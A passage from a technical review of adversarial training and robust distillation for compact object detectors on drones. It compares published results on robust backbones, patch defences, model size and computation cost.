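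Earlier papers had tested their models with PGD whose step size α equalled the budget ε. With ε = α = 8 and a start from the clean image, the attack can only change a colour value by −8, 0 or +8. Li and colleagues used 20 steps of α = 2, which allows nine possible changes and lets the attack make finer adjustments. They attacked the class term of the loss, the box term, or both terms combined using CWAT's weights. The table gives AP50 on clean images and under the class-term attack at ε = 8. This attack was usually the strongest of the three or close to it.

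| Training | SSD, clean | SSD, attacked | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 1.3 | 80.4 | 0.1 |
| AARD | 75.4 | 0.7 | – | – |
| MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 60.0 | 18.2 |
| CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 58.2 | 19.1 |
| Plain adversarial training | 54.8 | 20.7 | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| MTD, robust backbone | 58.3 | 25.1 | 70.0 | 30.8 |
| CWAT, robust backbone | 57.4 | 27.7 | 69.0 | 32.2 |
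| Plain, robust backbone | 58.2 | 25.2 | 69.7 | 32.2 |

AARD (2022) adds a small network that tries to recognize attacked images, so that the detector can process them differently from clean ones. AARD reported an AP50 of 41.5 under the class attack. Li and colleagues used the released code and weights with the same ε, changed only the step size, and measured 0.7, which is lower than the undefended detector's score. The small network reacted only to large perturbations and missed attacks made of several small updates. In hindsight, AARD's clean score was a warning, since it fell by less than one point, while the methods that survived the test lost about twenty.

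The choice of which loss term to attack hardly matters here, although it seemed important on KITTI. MTD and CWAT are within about two points of plain adversarial training on the total loss. This does not directly contradict Choi and Tian, since SSD has no separate objectness score, and it fits their result on the larger COCO dataset.

### Starting from a robust backbone

The results in the last three rows of the table come from starting with a differently trained backbone. Developers normally take a backbone already trained to classify images in ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and then train the whole detector on a smaller detection dataset. Earlier work started from an ordinary backbone and introduced attacks only while training the detector. Li and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 backbone that had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet, and left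 the detector's structure unchanged.

Li and colleagues also replaced PGD training with "free" adversarial training. In ten-step PGD training, each weight update needs ten forward and backward passes for the attack and another for the weights. The free method computes the gradients for the pixels and the weights in a single backward pass, updates the perturbation and the weights together, and then repeats the same batch starting from the updated perturbation. They ran each batch four times in a row and cut the number of passes through the dataset to a quarter, which kept total computation close to that of ordinary training.

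Finally, they set the backbone's learning rate to a tenth of the usual value. Their tests with Faster R-CNN on VOC support this choice. All four versions used the AdamW optimizer.

| Backbone at the start | Learning rate of the backbone | Clean AP50 | AP50 under the class attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Full | 48.4 | 18.3 |
| Adversarially trained | Full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Adversarially trained | One tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |
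| Adversarially trained | Zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |

Detection training at the full learning rate destroys most of the robustness that the backbone started with. Freezing the backbone preserves nearly all of it, but the detector then adapts less well to its new task. Longer training does not make up for the lack of a robust backbone. When Li and colleagues trained detectors with an ordinary backbone for several times as long, robust accuracy levelled off well below that of the recipe.

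The reason the backbone matters so much is less certain. Li and colleagues suggest that a perturbation grows as it passes through the layers, so a network has to suppress it early. They tested this by adversarially training either the earlier or the later half of a ResNet-50 classifier on 100 ImageNet classes. Under attack at ε = 4, the classifier's accuracy was 38.6% when they trained the earlier half this way and 9.9% when they trained the later half. This is one experiment on a classifier, but it agrees with the frozen-backbone result.

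A shared backbone also helps the attacker. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred more easily between detectors with the same backbone and different heads than between detectors with different backbones. A drone maker who starts from a published robust backbone saves a great deal of computation, but an attacker can download the same backbone and use it to build a better substitute model for transfer attacks.

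### Robust accuracy on COCO

COCO is harder than VOC, with 80 classes and many small objects. Li and colleagues trained three detectors on COCO's 118,287 training images and attacked them at ε = 4. They used Faster R-CNN, FCOS (a one-stage detector like YOLO) and DN-DETR (a variant of DETR), all with a ResNet-50 backbone. The columns for small objects give the stricter AP50–95, so they are not comparable with the AP50 columns.

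| Detector | Training | AP50, clean | AP50, attacked | AP small, clean | AP small, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Ordinary | 60.9 | 1.4 | 26.4 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 35.6 | 17.7 | 12.5 | 4.8 |
| FCOS | Adversarial, robust backbone | 46.6 | 25.2 | 16.4 | 6.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 62.2 | 0.1 | 24.3 | 0.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 41.2 | 18.6 | 13.1 | 4.1 |
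| Faster R-CNN | Adversarial, robust backbone | 49.3 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 5.6 |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 61.9 | 0.2 | 19.4 | 0.0 |
| DN-DETR | Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 44.8 | 18.4 | 10.7 | 3.9 |
| DN-DETR | Adversarial, robust backbone | 49.1 | 27.7 | 12.5 | 5.3 |

The three robust detectors score within three points of each other under attack, although their heads have little in common, so one-stage detectors don't seem to be at a disadvantage once the backbone is robust. Replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T, a newer backbone of similar size that resists attacks better on ImageNet, raised the attacked AP50 of FCOS from 25.2 to 31.7. Moving computation from the head to the backbone added another 1.6 points.

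Under attack, even at this small ε, the best of these detectors reaches little more than half the AP50 of an ordinary detector on clean images. The remaining errors are mostly missed objects and background patches detected as objects.

Detectors perform worst on small objects, which are most of what a drone sees. COCO counts an object as small if it covers less than 32 × 32 pixels, which includes the 34-pixel-long car seen from 50 metres in the earlier example. With the robust ResNet-50 backbone, all three detectors keep only 5 to 7 points of AP on small objects under attack. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness at each size follows the clean accuracy at that size. The sizes do rank in the same order on both measures, but small objects also lose a larger share of their clean AP. Under attack, the robust FCOS keeps 55% of its clean AP on large objects, 48% on medium ones and 39% on small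 ones.

### What the training costs

Li and colleagues compared the free method with full ten-step PGD training on VOC. By their estimate, PGD training took as long as 20 standard training schedules and the free method as long as 2. The results were practically equal: PGD training scored 68.9 on clean images and 32.4 under attack, and the free method scored 69.7 and 32.2. The robust backbone has to be trained separately, and adversarial training on ImageNet usually takes three to four times as long as ordinary training. A drone maker can skip this step if a suitable backbone is already public.

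In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) saved memory by updating only about 5% of the weights of large image classifiers, and came close to or exceeded the robustness of full training. The method still computes every gradient, so it doesn't reduce computation. Memory during training is hardly a problem for a compact detector with a few million parameters.

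The loss of clean accuracy is harder to avoid. With the recipe, AP50 on clean images fell by 11 points for Faster R-CNN and 18 for SSD on VOC, and by 13 to 14 for the three detectors on COCO. Results from classifiers suggest that such losses are normal. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture. The average loss on ImageNet at ε = 4 was 8.5 percentage points. At ε = 8, it was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, which has tiny images in 10 classes, and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes. Only two models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by 0.4 points. Classification accuracy and AP50 are different measures, so the losses can't be compared directly.

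A developer can choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. When Li and colleagues repeated each batch twice instead of four times, the clean AP50 of Faster R-CNN on VOC rose from 69.7 to 75.7, and its AP50 under attack fell from 32.2 to 25.7. An operator who expects an attack on one flight in a thousand would probably prefer the less robust version, or even an ordinary detector, because the loss of clean accuracy affects every flight.

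Adversarial training adds no computation at inference, which is its main attraction for onboard use. In Rey and colleagues' measurements of a working drone system, only one configuration met the 33.3 ms budget, with 3.3 ms to spare. A defence that inspects or cleans each frame has to run within those 3.3 ms. Adversarial training loses its advantage if the developer moves up from a nano to a small model to recover the lost clean accuracy.

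### Training against patches

All these detectors were trained against faint changes to the whole image, but the realistic threat to a drone is a printed patch. Robustness to one attack does not guarantee robustness to another. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that driving models trained only on RP2, an attack that imitates stickers on road signs, failed against gradient-based attacks on the pixels. Training on a mixture of attacks gave more even protection but had some drawbacks.

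*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines both threats in one training procedure. For every object in a training image, it places a square patch at a random position inside the object's box. The position varies because the detector could otherwise learn to locate the box from the patch. The method divides the patch into smaller squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients, where changes do the most damage. It then adds a faint perturbation with ε = 4 to the whole image and trains the detector with the free method, again starting from an adversarially trained backbone.

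The training combines patches with a faint perturbation because patches alone did not prepare the detector for patterns that cover a whole garment. Doubling the size of the training patches sharply reduced robustness, perhaps because they then hid so much of the object that the detector had little left to learn from. With the combined method, a Faster R-CNN for detecting people reached an AP of 60.2 against one adversarial clothing pattern and 56.4 against another, both in adaptive attacks. The first result was 29.7 points higher than that of the best earlier defence. A garment seen from the ground fills far more pixels than a car roof seen from a drone, so these results may not carry over to aerial images.

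Patch training also lowers accuracy on clean images. *IPG* (2025) introduces a method for generating varied training patches. Half of the training images were left clean to protect clean accuracy, but the trained model still scored lower than the original on clean COCO images.

### Aerial detectors with few training images

Adversarial training needs a lot of data, and a drone operator may have only a few hundred labelled images of the place where the drone will fly. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *ARMOR*, using 780 training images and 63 test images from the street scene that Du and colleagues had filmed from a balcony. They started with a YOLOv3 detector with over 60 million parameters, already trained to find cars in other aerial images. Ordinary adversarial training on the new images was highly unstable, and the detector performed poorly even without an attack.

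ARMOR avoids the inner maximization. After a phase of normal training on the local images, it blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes and pastes a patch of random colours onto each car, so the detector has to recognize the car from its visible parts alone. A detector trained only on these images starts to treat anything that isn't black as a car, so the last phase mixes the original images back in.

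Wang, Lau and colleagues mainly report the average confidence for the cars in the test images. The third column of the table shows this confidence with a patch made for the original detector. The fourth column shows it with a patch made for the model in that row, and the last column gives the AP with the same patch.

| Training on the local images | Confidence, clean | Confidence, transferred patch | Confidence, own patch | AP, own patch |
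|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Normal | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Normal, with simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| The same, with random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

ARMOR is far ahead on confidence, but simulated weather alone does nearly as well on AP, with 0.95 against 0.97. AP depends only on the order of the scores, so an AP of 0.95 means the attacked cars still scored higher than almost everything else in the scene, even though their average score had dropped to 0.14. An operator could recover most of them by lowering the detection threshold from 0.5. This is easier with a fixed camera, whose background never changes, than with a moving drone, where a low threshold would produce false detections in new surroundings.

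Wang, Lau and colleagues also tested 541 drone images of a car park. With a patch made for the model under attack, the average confidence was 0.43 after normal training with simulated weather and 0.71 with ARMOR. They give no AP for this test, so the advantage in a changing scene remains unclear. In the street scene, the strongest of their further attacks on ARMOR lowered the confidence to 0.48, just below the usual threshold, so the 0.62 in the table is not the worst case.

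The printed patches gave similar results. On real cars in the street, the average confidence was 0.38 with the normally trained detector and 0.75 with ARMOR. In a motion-blur test with palm-sized toy cars, ARMOR's confidence with the patch was 0.59, against 0.23 for the normal detector. Without a patch, however, blur lowered ARMOR's confidence to 0.65, while the normal detector's stayed at 0.95. Most drone flights involve blur and very few involve adversarial patches, so this loss could matter more than the gain.

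One test of ARMOR used the nano model YOLOv11n, which has 3 million parameters. A patch made for YOLOv3 lowered the confidence of the normally trained version from 0.66 to 0.55 and left the ARMOR version at 0.68. Both stayed above the threshold. The test didn't include a patch made for YOLOv11n, so it gives little evidence of how the model would perform against a well-informed attacker.

*Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness* (Ci, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines the ideas behind MTD and CWAT for larger aerial datasets. The method attacks the class, box and confidence terms during training and balances the loss across classes. The paper reports substantial gains in mAP under PGD, with high clean accuracy, on VOC and on DIOR, a dataset of aerial and satellite images. AARD's developers had reported similar gains alongside high clean accuracy,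 so the attack's step size is the first thing to check in such results.

### The size of the robust detectors

The detectors that Li and colleagues trained on COCO have the best-documented robustness. With the ConvNeXt-T backbone, they have 36 to 48 million parameters and need 103 to 210 billion operations (GFLOPs) per image. YOLO26n has 2.4 million parameters and needs 5.4 billion operations, so the robust detectors need roughly 19 to 39 times as much computation. Part of the difference comes from their larger input images, which are up to 1333 × 800 pixels instead of 640 × 640. If the published counts are for 1333 × 800 images, the robust detectors still need about 7 to 15 times as much computation per pixel.

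These detectors ran at only 20 to 26 frames per second on an RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card that draws far more power than any board Rey and colleagues tested. None would meet a 33.3 ms frame budget (30 frames per second) on that card, let alone on a Jetson Orin Nano.

The recipe doesn't require a large network, but its most important part is an adversarially pretrained backbone, and no public one exists for small detectors. The public backbones that Li and colleagues used, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T, each have several times as many parameters as an entire nano YOLO. Anyone building a robust nano detector would first have to adversarially train its backbone on ImageNet, and a network that small might not learn to resist attacks and still classify well.

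## Whether small detectors can hold robustness

It is still unclear whether a compact detector could be as robust as the much larger ones Li and colleagues trained, because researchers have compared robustness across model sizes mainly in image classifiers and undefended detectors.

### The capacity argument

An ordinary classifier has to put each training image on the correct side of its decision boundary. A robust classifier has to do the same for the image's whole neighbourhood, which is every image that differs from it by at most ε in each colour value. For a linear classifier with score w·x + b and labels y = +1 or −1, the two conditions are:

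ordinary: y(w·x + b) > 0

robust: y(w·x + b) > ε‖w‖₁

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. It appears because the worst attack moves every colour value by ε in the most harmful direction, so the small shifts add up.

A straight boundary can meet the first condition but fail the second. Suppose each image had only two values, with class A at the points (0, 0) and (10, 0) and class B at (5, 3). A horizontal line at height 1.5 separates the classes. With ε = 2, each point becomes a square 4 units wide. The squares don't overlap, so a robust boundary exists, but it can't be straight. The A squares reach up to height 2 and the B square reaches down to height 1, so the boundary has to dip between the A squares to pass below the B square. A neural network uses its units to form such bends, so more bends need more units.

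When Madry and colleagues introduced PGD training in 2018, they argued that a network needs more capacity to be robust than to learn the ordinary task. In their experiments on handwritten digits, a very small network could learn the ordinary task but learned nothing useful under PGD training, while wider versions of the same network succeeded. Later work on small models often starts from this argument. *ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025) and *Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation with Enhanced Teacher Knowledge* (Park and Min, 2024) both cite the limited capacity of lightweight networks as a reason for their methods.

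The argument shows that robustness needs a more complex function, but not how many parameters that function needs. A network with 3 million parameters might be far too small, or it might have spare capacity that ordinary training leaves unused.

### Size and robustness in image classifiers

In *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers of different sizes with squeeze training, a variant of adversarial training. They tested the classifiers at ε = 8 with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone. The table gives accuracy in percent.

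| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 46 million | 84.8 | 54.3 | 29.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 83.4 | 50.0 | 26.0 |
| MobileNet-V2 | about 2 million | 80.1 | 47.1 | 24.6 |

The smallest network is 7.2 points less robust than the largest on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 points less robust on CIFAR-100. Some of this gap has little to do with attacks, since the smaller networks also classify clean images less accurately. After ordinary training, ResNet-18 classified 95.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and MobileNet-V2 91.8%, a gap of 3.5 points. After squeeze training, the gap between the same two networks under attack was 2.9 points. The networks also differ in design, so size may not explain all of the difference in robustness.

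In *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers of different sizes with the same method and the same 46-million-parameter teacher. These are their results on CIFAR-10, again with AutoAttack.

| Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 78.9 | 44.3 |
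| 5 million | 81.9 | 48.8 |
| 11 million | 83.6 | 51.8 |
| 21 million | 83.9 | 53.5 |

Accuracy drops by 5.1 points on clean images and 9.2 points under attack between the largest classifier and the smallest. Size therefore affects robustness more than it affects clean accuracy here, as expected from the capacity argument. But robustness declines gradually, by about 2 points each time the parameter count is halved, and even the classifier with 1 million parameters keeps most of it. Compact detectors have 2 to 12 million parameters, and the results show no sign of a threshold in this range below which training fails. However, CIFAR-10 images are only 32 × 32 pixels, so a threshold for detection could be much higher.

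*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) covers much larger models and reports a steeper trend, with the average attack success rate falling by 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The attacks are random perturbations, masks, pasted objects, image corruptions and unusual renderings of objects. None uses the model's gradients, so the trend reflects tolerance of disturbances more than resistance to an attacker.

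### Undefended detectors of different sizes

The YOLOv8 family is convenient for comparisons because it has five sizes, from nano (n) to extra large (x). Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, attacked undefended models of all five sizes. Their method repeatedly adds the gradient of the detector's loss to the pixels inside the predicted boxes. It can stop when the detector no longer finds any objects or when the distortion reaches a chosen limit. They define distortion as 1 minus the correlation between the original and altered images, so 0 means no change.

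YOLOv8n needed the least distortion and YOLOv8x the most. The last column of the table gives the distortion for one photograph of a bear. The other columns give mAP on COCO, counting only detections with a confidence of at least 0.5, which makes the clean scores lower than usual.

| Detector | Clean | Attack made for this detector | Attack made for YOLOv8n | Attack made for YOLOv8x | Distortion, one image |
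|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 25.0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.4 | 0.0004 |
| YOLOv8s | 33.3 | 0.03 | 18.1 | 2.9 | 0.0038 |
| YOLOv8m | 37.0 | 0.02 | 25.2 | 5.5 | 0.0075 |
| YOLOv8l | 38.9 | 0.02 | 28.3 | 6.5 | 0.0420 |
| YOLOv8x | 40.0 | 0.05 | 29.5 | 0.05 | 0.0564 |

Fooling YOLOv8x took about 140 times as much distortion as fooling YOLOv8n in this image. Pham and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, but the measurement has two weaknesses. First, a larger model usually detects more objects with more confidence, so the attack must suppress more before it can stop. Second, the method doesn't search for the smallest distortion that works, so a slower attack on a large network may add more noise than it needs. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector still pushed every model size below 0.1 mAP, and Pham and colleagues describe the changes as hard for people to see, even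 for YOLOv8x.

These differences are little guide to what adversarial training could achieve. In experiments by Li, Liu and colleagues, ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 both had an accuracy of 0.00% under AutoAttack after ordinary training. Standard PGD training raised this to 48.0% and 45.1%, which could not have been predicted by comparing the undefended networks. Likewise, a nano detector that is easier to fool before adversarial training may still gain as much from it as a larger one.

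Larger models can be more vulnerable than smaller ones to backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns to respond to a hidden trigger. *ShrinkBox* (2025) tested such an attack on small and medium versions of YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 and found the medium versions easier to compromise. This may be because a larger model has more capacity to learn the attacker's rule alongside its normal task.

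### Transfer between model sizes

The table also shows how well a perturbation made for one model works on another, which matters when attackers don't have the drone's own model. The perturbation for YOLOv8x lowered YOLOv8n's score from 25.0 to 1.4, while the perturbation for YOLOv8n only lowered YOLOv8x's score from 40.0 to 29.5. Pham and colleagues attribute the difference to more general patterns learned from the larger model. But the perturbations for YOLOv8x also contain much more noise, which would help them against any detector.

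Patches provide a fairer comparison because researchers can make them all the same size. In *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024) made ten patches for each of 28 real-time detectors and tested every patch on all 28. They placed the patches on people in photographs taken from the ground. Within a family, patches made for larger models usually transferred better, and those made for YOLOv8n and YOLOv8s transferred poorly. YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 resisted patches from other families best, but only in their larger versions.

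*Adversarial Attacks Against AI-Powered Object Detection in Low-Altitude Defense* (2026), published in the *Transactions of Beijing Institute of Technology*, used patches to attack YOLOv8 models on MAR20, a dataset of aircraft seen from above. The patches' average success rate was 78.9%, and more than 65% when they were transferred between sizes of YOLOv8. These averages don't show whether the small models were more vulnerable than the large ones.

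In *Patch of Invisibility* (2023), patches optimized on the small detectors Tiny-YOLOv3 and Tiny-YOLOv4 also worked well against YOLOv5s, so an attacker doesn't always need a large substitute model. Still, an attacker who knows only that a drone runs some version of YOLOv8 would do well to start with the largest published one. Keeping the onboard model's exact size secret therefore offers little protection.

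### Repeated training against patches

To learn what adversarial training can do for small detectors, researchers would have to apply it to several sizes of the same model family, and none of the detector studies above did. The earlier test of a nano model with ARMOR didn't include a patch made for that model, and the work on YOLOv3-tiny, YOLOv5s and YOLOv8s, discussed below, concerns latency attacks.

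*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a small detector can hold robustness against patches. It uses YOLOv10b, which has about 19 million parameters and is somewhat larger than a compact detector. The researchers made a patch that hides people from the ordinary model, trained the model on COCO images containing that patch, made a new patch for the trained model, and repeated the cycle up to five times. During training, each person in an image had a 25% chance of carrying a patch.

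Training on a single new patch in each round gave weak protection. Patches lowered AP by an average of 0.10 more than plain grey squares of the same size, and by up to 0.16 more. Later patches were more damaging than the first one. Using three patches per round helped, but some models then became less resistant to patches from earlier rounds. Keeping all earlier patches in the training set largely solved this. Bayer, Becker and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone isn't enough against such an attacker.

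Blaming the model's size would be premature. Its clean AP fell only from 0.59 to 0.58, and a network at the limit of its capacity would probably have lost more accuracy on clean images. The training patches also stayed fixed within each round, whereas PBCAT computes new patches throughout training, which gives the detector less chance to memorize particular patterns.

### Robust distillation

Robust distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a larger network, the teacher, that has already been through adversarial training. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, introduced the method, known as ARD. As Park and Min write it, the student's weights minimize:

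(1 − α) · CE(S(x), y) + α · KL(S(x′), T(x))

S and T are the class probabilities from the student and the teacher, x is the clean image, and y is its true label. The attacked image x′ lies within ε of x and maximizes the student's error, CE(S(x′), y), where CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The weight of the attacked image is α.

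The student therefore has to give the same answer on the attacked image as the teacher gives on the clean one. Suppose the teacher assigns 0.7 to "car", 0.2 to "truck" and 0.1 to "bus", and the student assigns 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 on the attacked image. Weighted by the teacher's probabilities, the divergence is:

0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.21

The distillation loss falls to zero when the student reaches 0.7 for "car". With the true label alone, the loss would still be 0.36 and would keep pushing the student towards complete certainty. Training for less certainty probably gives the student a simpler function to learn, which matters most when its capacity is small.

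Later methods changed the targets and the attack. RSLAD (2021) drops the true label and uses the teacher's probabilities for both the clean and the attacked image:

(1 − α) · KL(S(x), T(x)) + α · KL(S(x′), T(x))

AdaAD (2023) runs the teacher on the attacked image x′ as well, and chooses x′ to maximize the difference between the student's and teacher's outputs.

CGARD, the method of Li, Liu and colleagues, searches for two altered images at once. One of them, x′, is hard for the student. For the other, x″, the teacher must be at least as confident in the true label as it was for the clean image. The student then minimizes:

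(1 − α) · KL(T(x″), S(x′)) + α · KL(T(x′), S(x′))

with α = 0.7. So it learns from the teacher's answers to both images, while its own answer is always for the hard one.

Li, Liu and colleagues reproduced the older methods and compared them on CIFAR-10. CGARD's teacher was the WideResNet in the first table, which was 54.3% accurate under attack.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, attacked | MobileNet-V2, clean | MobileNet-V2, attacked |
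|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.5 | 48.0 | 80.0 | 45.1 |
| Squeeze training | 83.4 | 50.0 | 80.1 | 47.1 |
| ARD | 83.3 | 50.0 | 81.8 | 48.7 |
| RSLAD | 83.0 | 51.5 | 83.1 | 50.3 |
| AdaAD | 84.3 | 52.0 | 83.9 | 50.0 |
| CGARD | 83.0 | 52.5 | 82.2 | 50.9 |

Compared with PGD training, CGARD made MobileNet-V2 5.8 points more robust and 2.2 points more accurate on clean images. Squeeze training is the fairer baseline because the teacher was trained that way too, and CGARD's gain in robustness over it is 3.7 points, about half of the gap between student and teacher. CGARD leads RSLAD and AdaAD by less than one point in most cases, and Li, Liu and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so the ranking of the newer methods is uncertain, but the advantage of distillation over plain PGD training is much clearer.

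The student keeps its original structure, so the gain requires no extra computation or memory in flight. Based on the trend in Takahashi and colleagues' table, a gain of 3.7 to 5.8 points would otherwise take roughly three to seven times as many parameters. This comparison is loose because it combines results from different networks.

With distillation, a developer has to repeat the training for every board. Mousavi and colleagues address this with ProARD, which trains one large network that contains more than 10¹⁹ possible smaller ones, all sharing its weights. The largest network acts as the teacher and the smaller ones as students, using the RSLAD loss. Training first varies the students' width, then also their depth, and finally the expansion inside their blocks. A search program then picks a student that fits the hardware. Mousavi and colleagues report gains of 13% in accuracy and 14%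 in robustness over picking students at random during training, but they don't show that a ProARD student is better than one with ordinary adversarial training.

A stronger teacher doesn't guarantee a stronger student. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) traces this to how often attacks made for the student also fool the teacher, and adjusts the weight of each training image accordingly. Park and Min point out that the student also copies the teacher's mistakes. When the teacher misclassifies an image, their method swaps the probabilities the teacher gave to the wrong class and the right one.

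### From classifiers to detectors

ARD, RSLAD, ProARD and CGARD are methods for classifiers, and their published tests don't include detection. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Self-Knowledge Distillation* (2021) applied distillation to robust detection, but in self-distillation a model learns from its own outputs, so the paper doesn't test whether a large detector can pass its robustness to a small one.

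The teacher's mistakes would be a bigger problem in detection. Li and colleagues' most accurate robust detector, a modified FCOS, has an mAP50–95 of 36.6 on clean COCO images, while YOLO26n reaches 40.9 after ordinary training. A nano student that copied this teacher on clean images would therefore learn from a detector less accurate than the student could be on its own. A developer could instead use an ordinary teacher for the clean images and a robust one for the attacked images. Takahashi and colleagues tried this with classifiers, and for students of 11 million parameters or more, the second teacher raised clean accuracy by up to about one point with almost no loss of robustness. At 1 million parameters, their version that copied the internal features of both teachers was less robust than the version with a single teacher. They suggest that a small student can't absorb as much from two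 very different teachers.

The loss would also need to change. Almost all of a detector's candidate boxes are background, so a student trained to match the teacher equally on every box would mostly learn to imitate it on background. The student would also have to match box positions, which aren't probabilities.

Computing time may be another reason why the experiment is missing. Takahashi and colleagues needed 260 minutes on an H100, a powerful data-centre GPU, to distil one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a single teacher. A 640 × 640 image has 400 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, and COCO has more than twice as many training images, so one pass through COCO involves nearly 950 times as many pixels.

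### Moving computation to the backbone

A developer can also shift computation from one part of the detector to another while keeping the total about the same. Li and colleagues found that the backbone matters more for robustness than the head, so they enlarged the backbone and shrank the head. They added three blocks to one stage of the ConvNeXt-T backbone. In Faster R-CNN and FCOS, they cut the head's width from 256 to 192 channels, and in DN-DETR they removed three of the six encoder layers. The table gives AP50 on COCO, with the attack on the class term at ε = 4.

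| Detector | Clean AP50 | Attacked AP50 | Operations (billions) | FPS on an RTX 3090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 55.4 → 56.5 | 32.4 → 33.3 | 209 → 170 | 25.4 → 25.6 |
| FCOS | 53.8 → 55.0 | 31.7 → 33.3 | 210 → 173 | 24.5 → 25.3 |
| DN-DETR | 52.0 → 53.0 | 32.0 → 32.8 | 103 → 114 | 20.0 → 20.1 |

AP50 under attack rose by 0.8 to 1.6 points at equal or slightly higher speed, and clean AP50 rose by a similar amount. On small objects under attack, however, the stricter AP changed by less than half a point in all three detectors and fell slightly in DN-DETR, so a drone that mostly films small objects would gain little.

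The FCOS head originally used 57% of all operations, so Li and colleagues could move many of them to the backbone. A nano YOLO has only 5 or 6 billion operations in total, and taking too many from the neck and head might lose the fine position information it needs for small targets. The changed backbone also needs its own adversarial pretraining on ImageNet, as Li and colleagues' backbone did.

### Higher input resolution

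A larger input image gives a distant car more pixels without adding parameters, but it requires more computation. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so its operations grow with the number of pixels. YOLO26n's developers report 5.4 billion operations at 640 × 640, which scales as follows. The last two columns use the earlier example of a camera 50 metres above the ground.

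| Input | Operations (billions) | Candidate boxes | Length of a car (pixels) | Width of a one-metre patch (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 × 640 | 5.4 | 8,400 | 34 | 8 |
| 960 × 960 | 12.2 | 18,900 | 51 | 11 |
| 1280 × 1280 | 21.6 | 33,600 | 68 | 15 |

Doubling the width and height of the input image quadruples the number of operations. A car and an adversarial patch both cover more pixels at the higher resolution, and patches in aerial images worked much better once they covered enough pixels. Higher resolution should therefore improve clean accuracy on small targets, but it could also let a patch work from farther away.

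The evidence that higher input resolution improves robustness is weak. Faster R-CNN benefited more than SSD from a robust backbone, which Li and colleagues attribute to its larger input. But the two detectors also differ in design, and with an ordinary backbone Faster R-CNN was slightly less robust than SSD despite receiving almost seven times as many pixels.

YOLO26s at 640 × 640 needs 20.7 billion operations, about as many as the nano model at 1280 × 1280, and has four times as many parameters. The small model may take only slightly longer per frame than the nano model. Rey and colleagues' speeds on the Orin Nano in FP16 correspond to 25.0 ms per frame for YOLOv8n and 26.4 ms for YOLOv8s, counting only the network, though energy per frame rose by 45%. If robustness is the aim, the small model seems the better use of the computation, unless the targets are so small that the detector misses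 them at 640 pixels even without an attack.

### Limited in principle or undertrained

One reading of these results is that a robust decision boundary is too complex for small models, so better training can only bring them closer to a low limit on robustness. The results of Takahashi and colleagues support this reading. With the same method and teacher, every reduction in model size lowered robustness more than it lowered clean accuracy.

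The second reading is that small models are mainly undertrained. Distillation made MobileNet-V2 both more robust and more accurate, which would be impossible if PGD training had already used up the model's capacity. Distillation also narrowed the gap between ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 under attack, from 2.9 points with PGD training to 1.6 with CGARD. Detectors probably have more room for improvement, since no robust backbone for a nano YOLO is publicly available. A developer who trained a nano detector without one would get a poor result and could easily blame the detector's size.

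Both readings seem partly right for classifiers. Size has a steady but moderate effect, and a better training method can offset a good part of it. The question is open for detectors, but even large models have low robust AP on small objects, which is a reason for caution.

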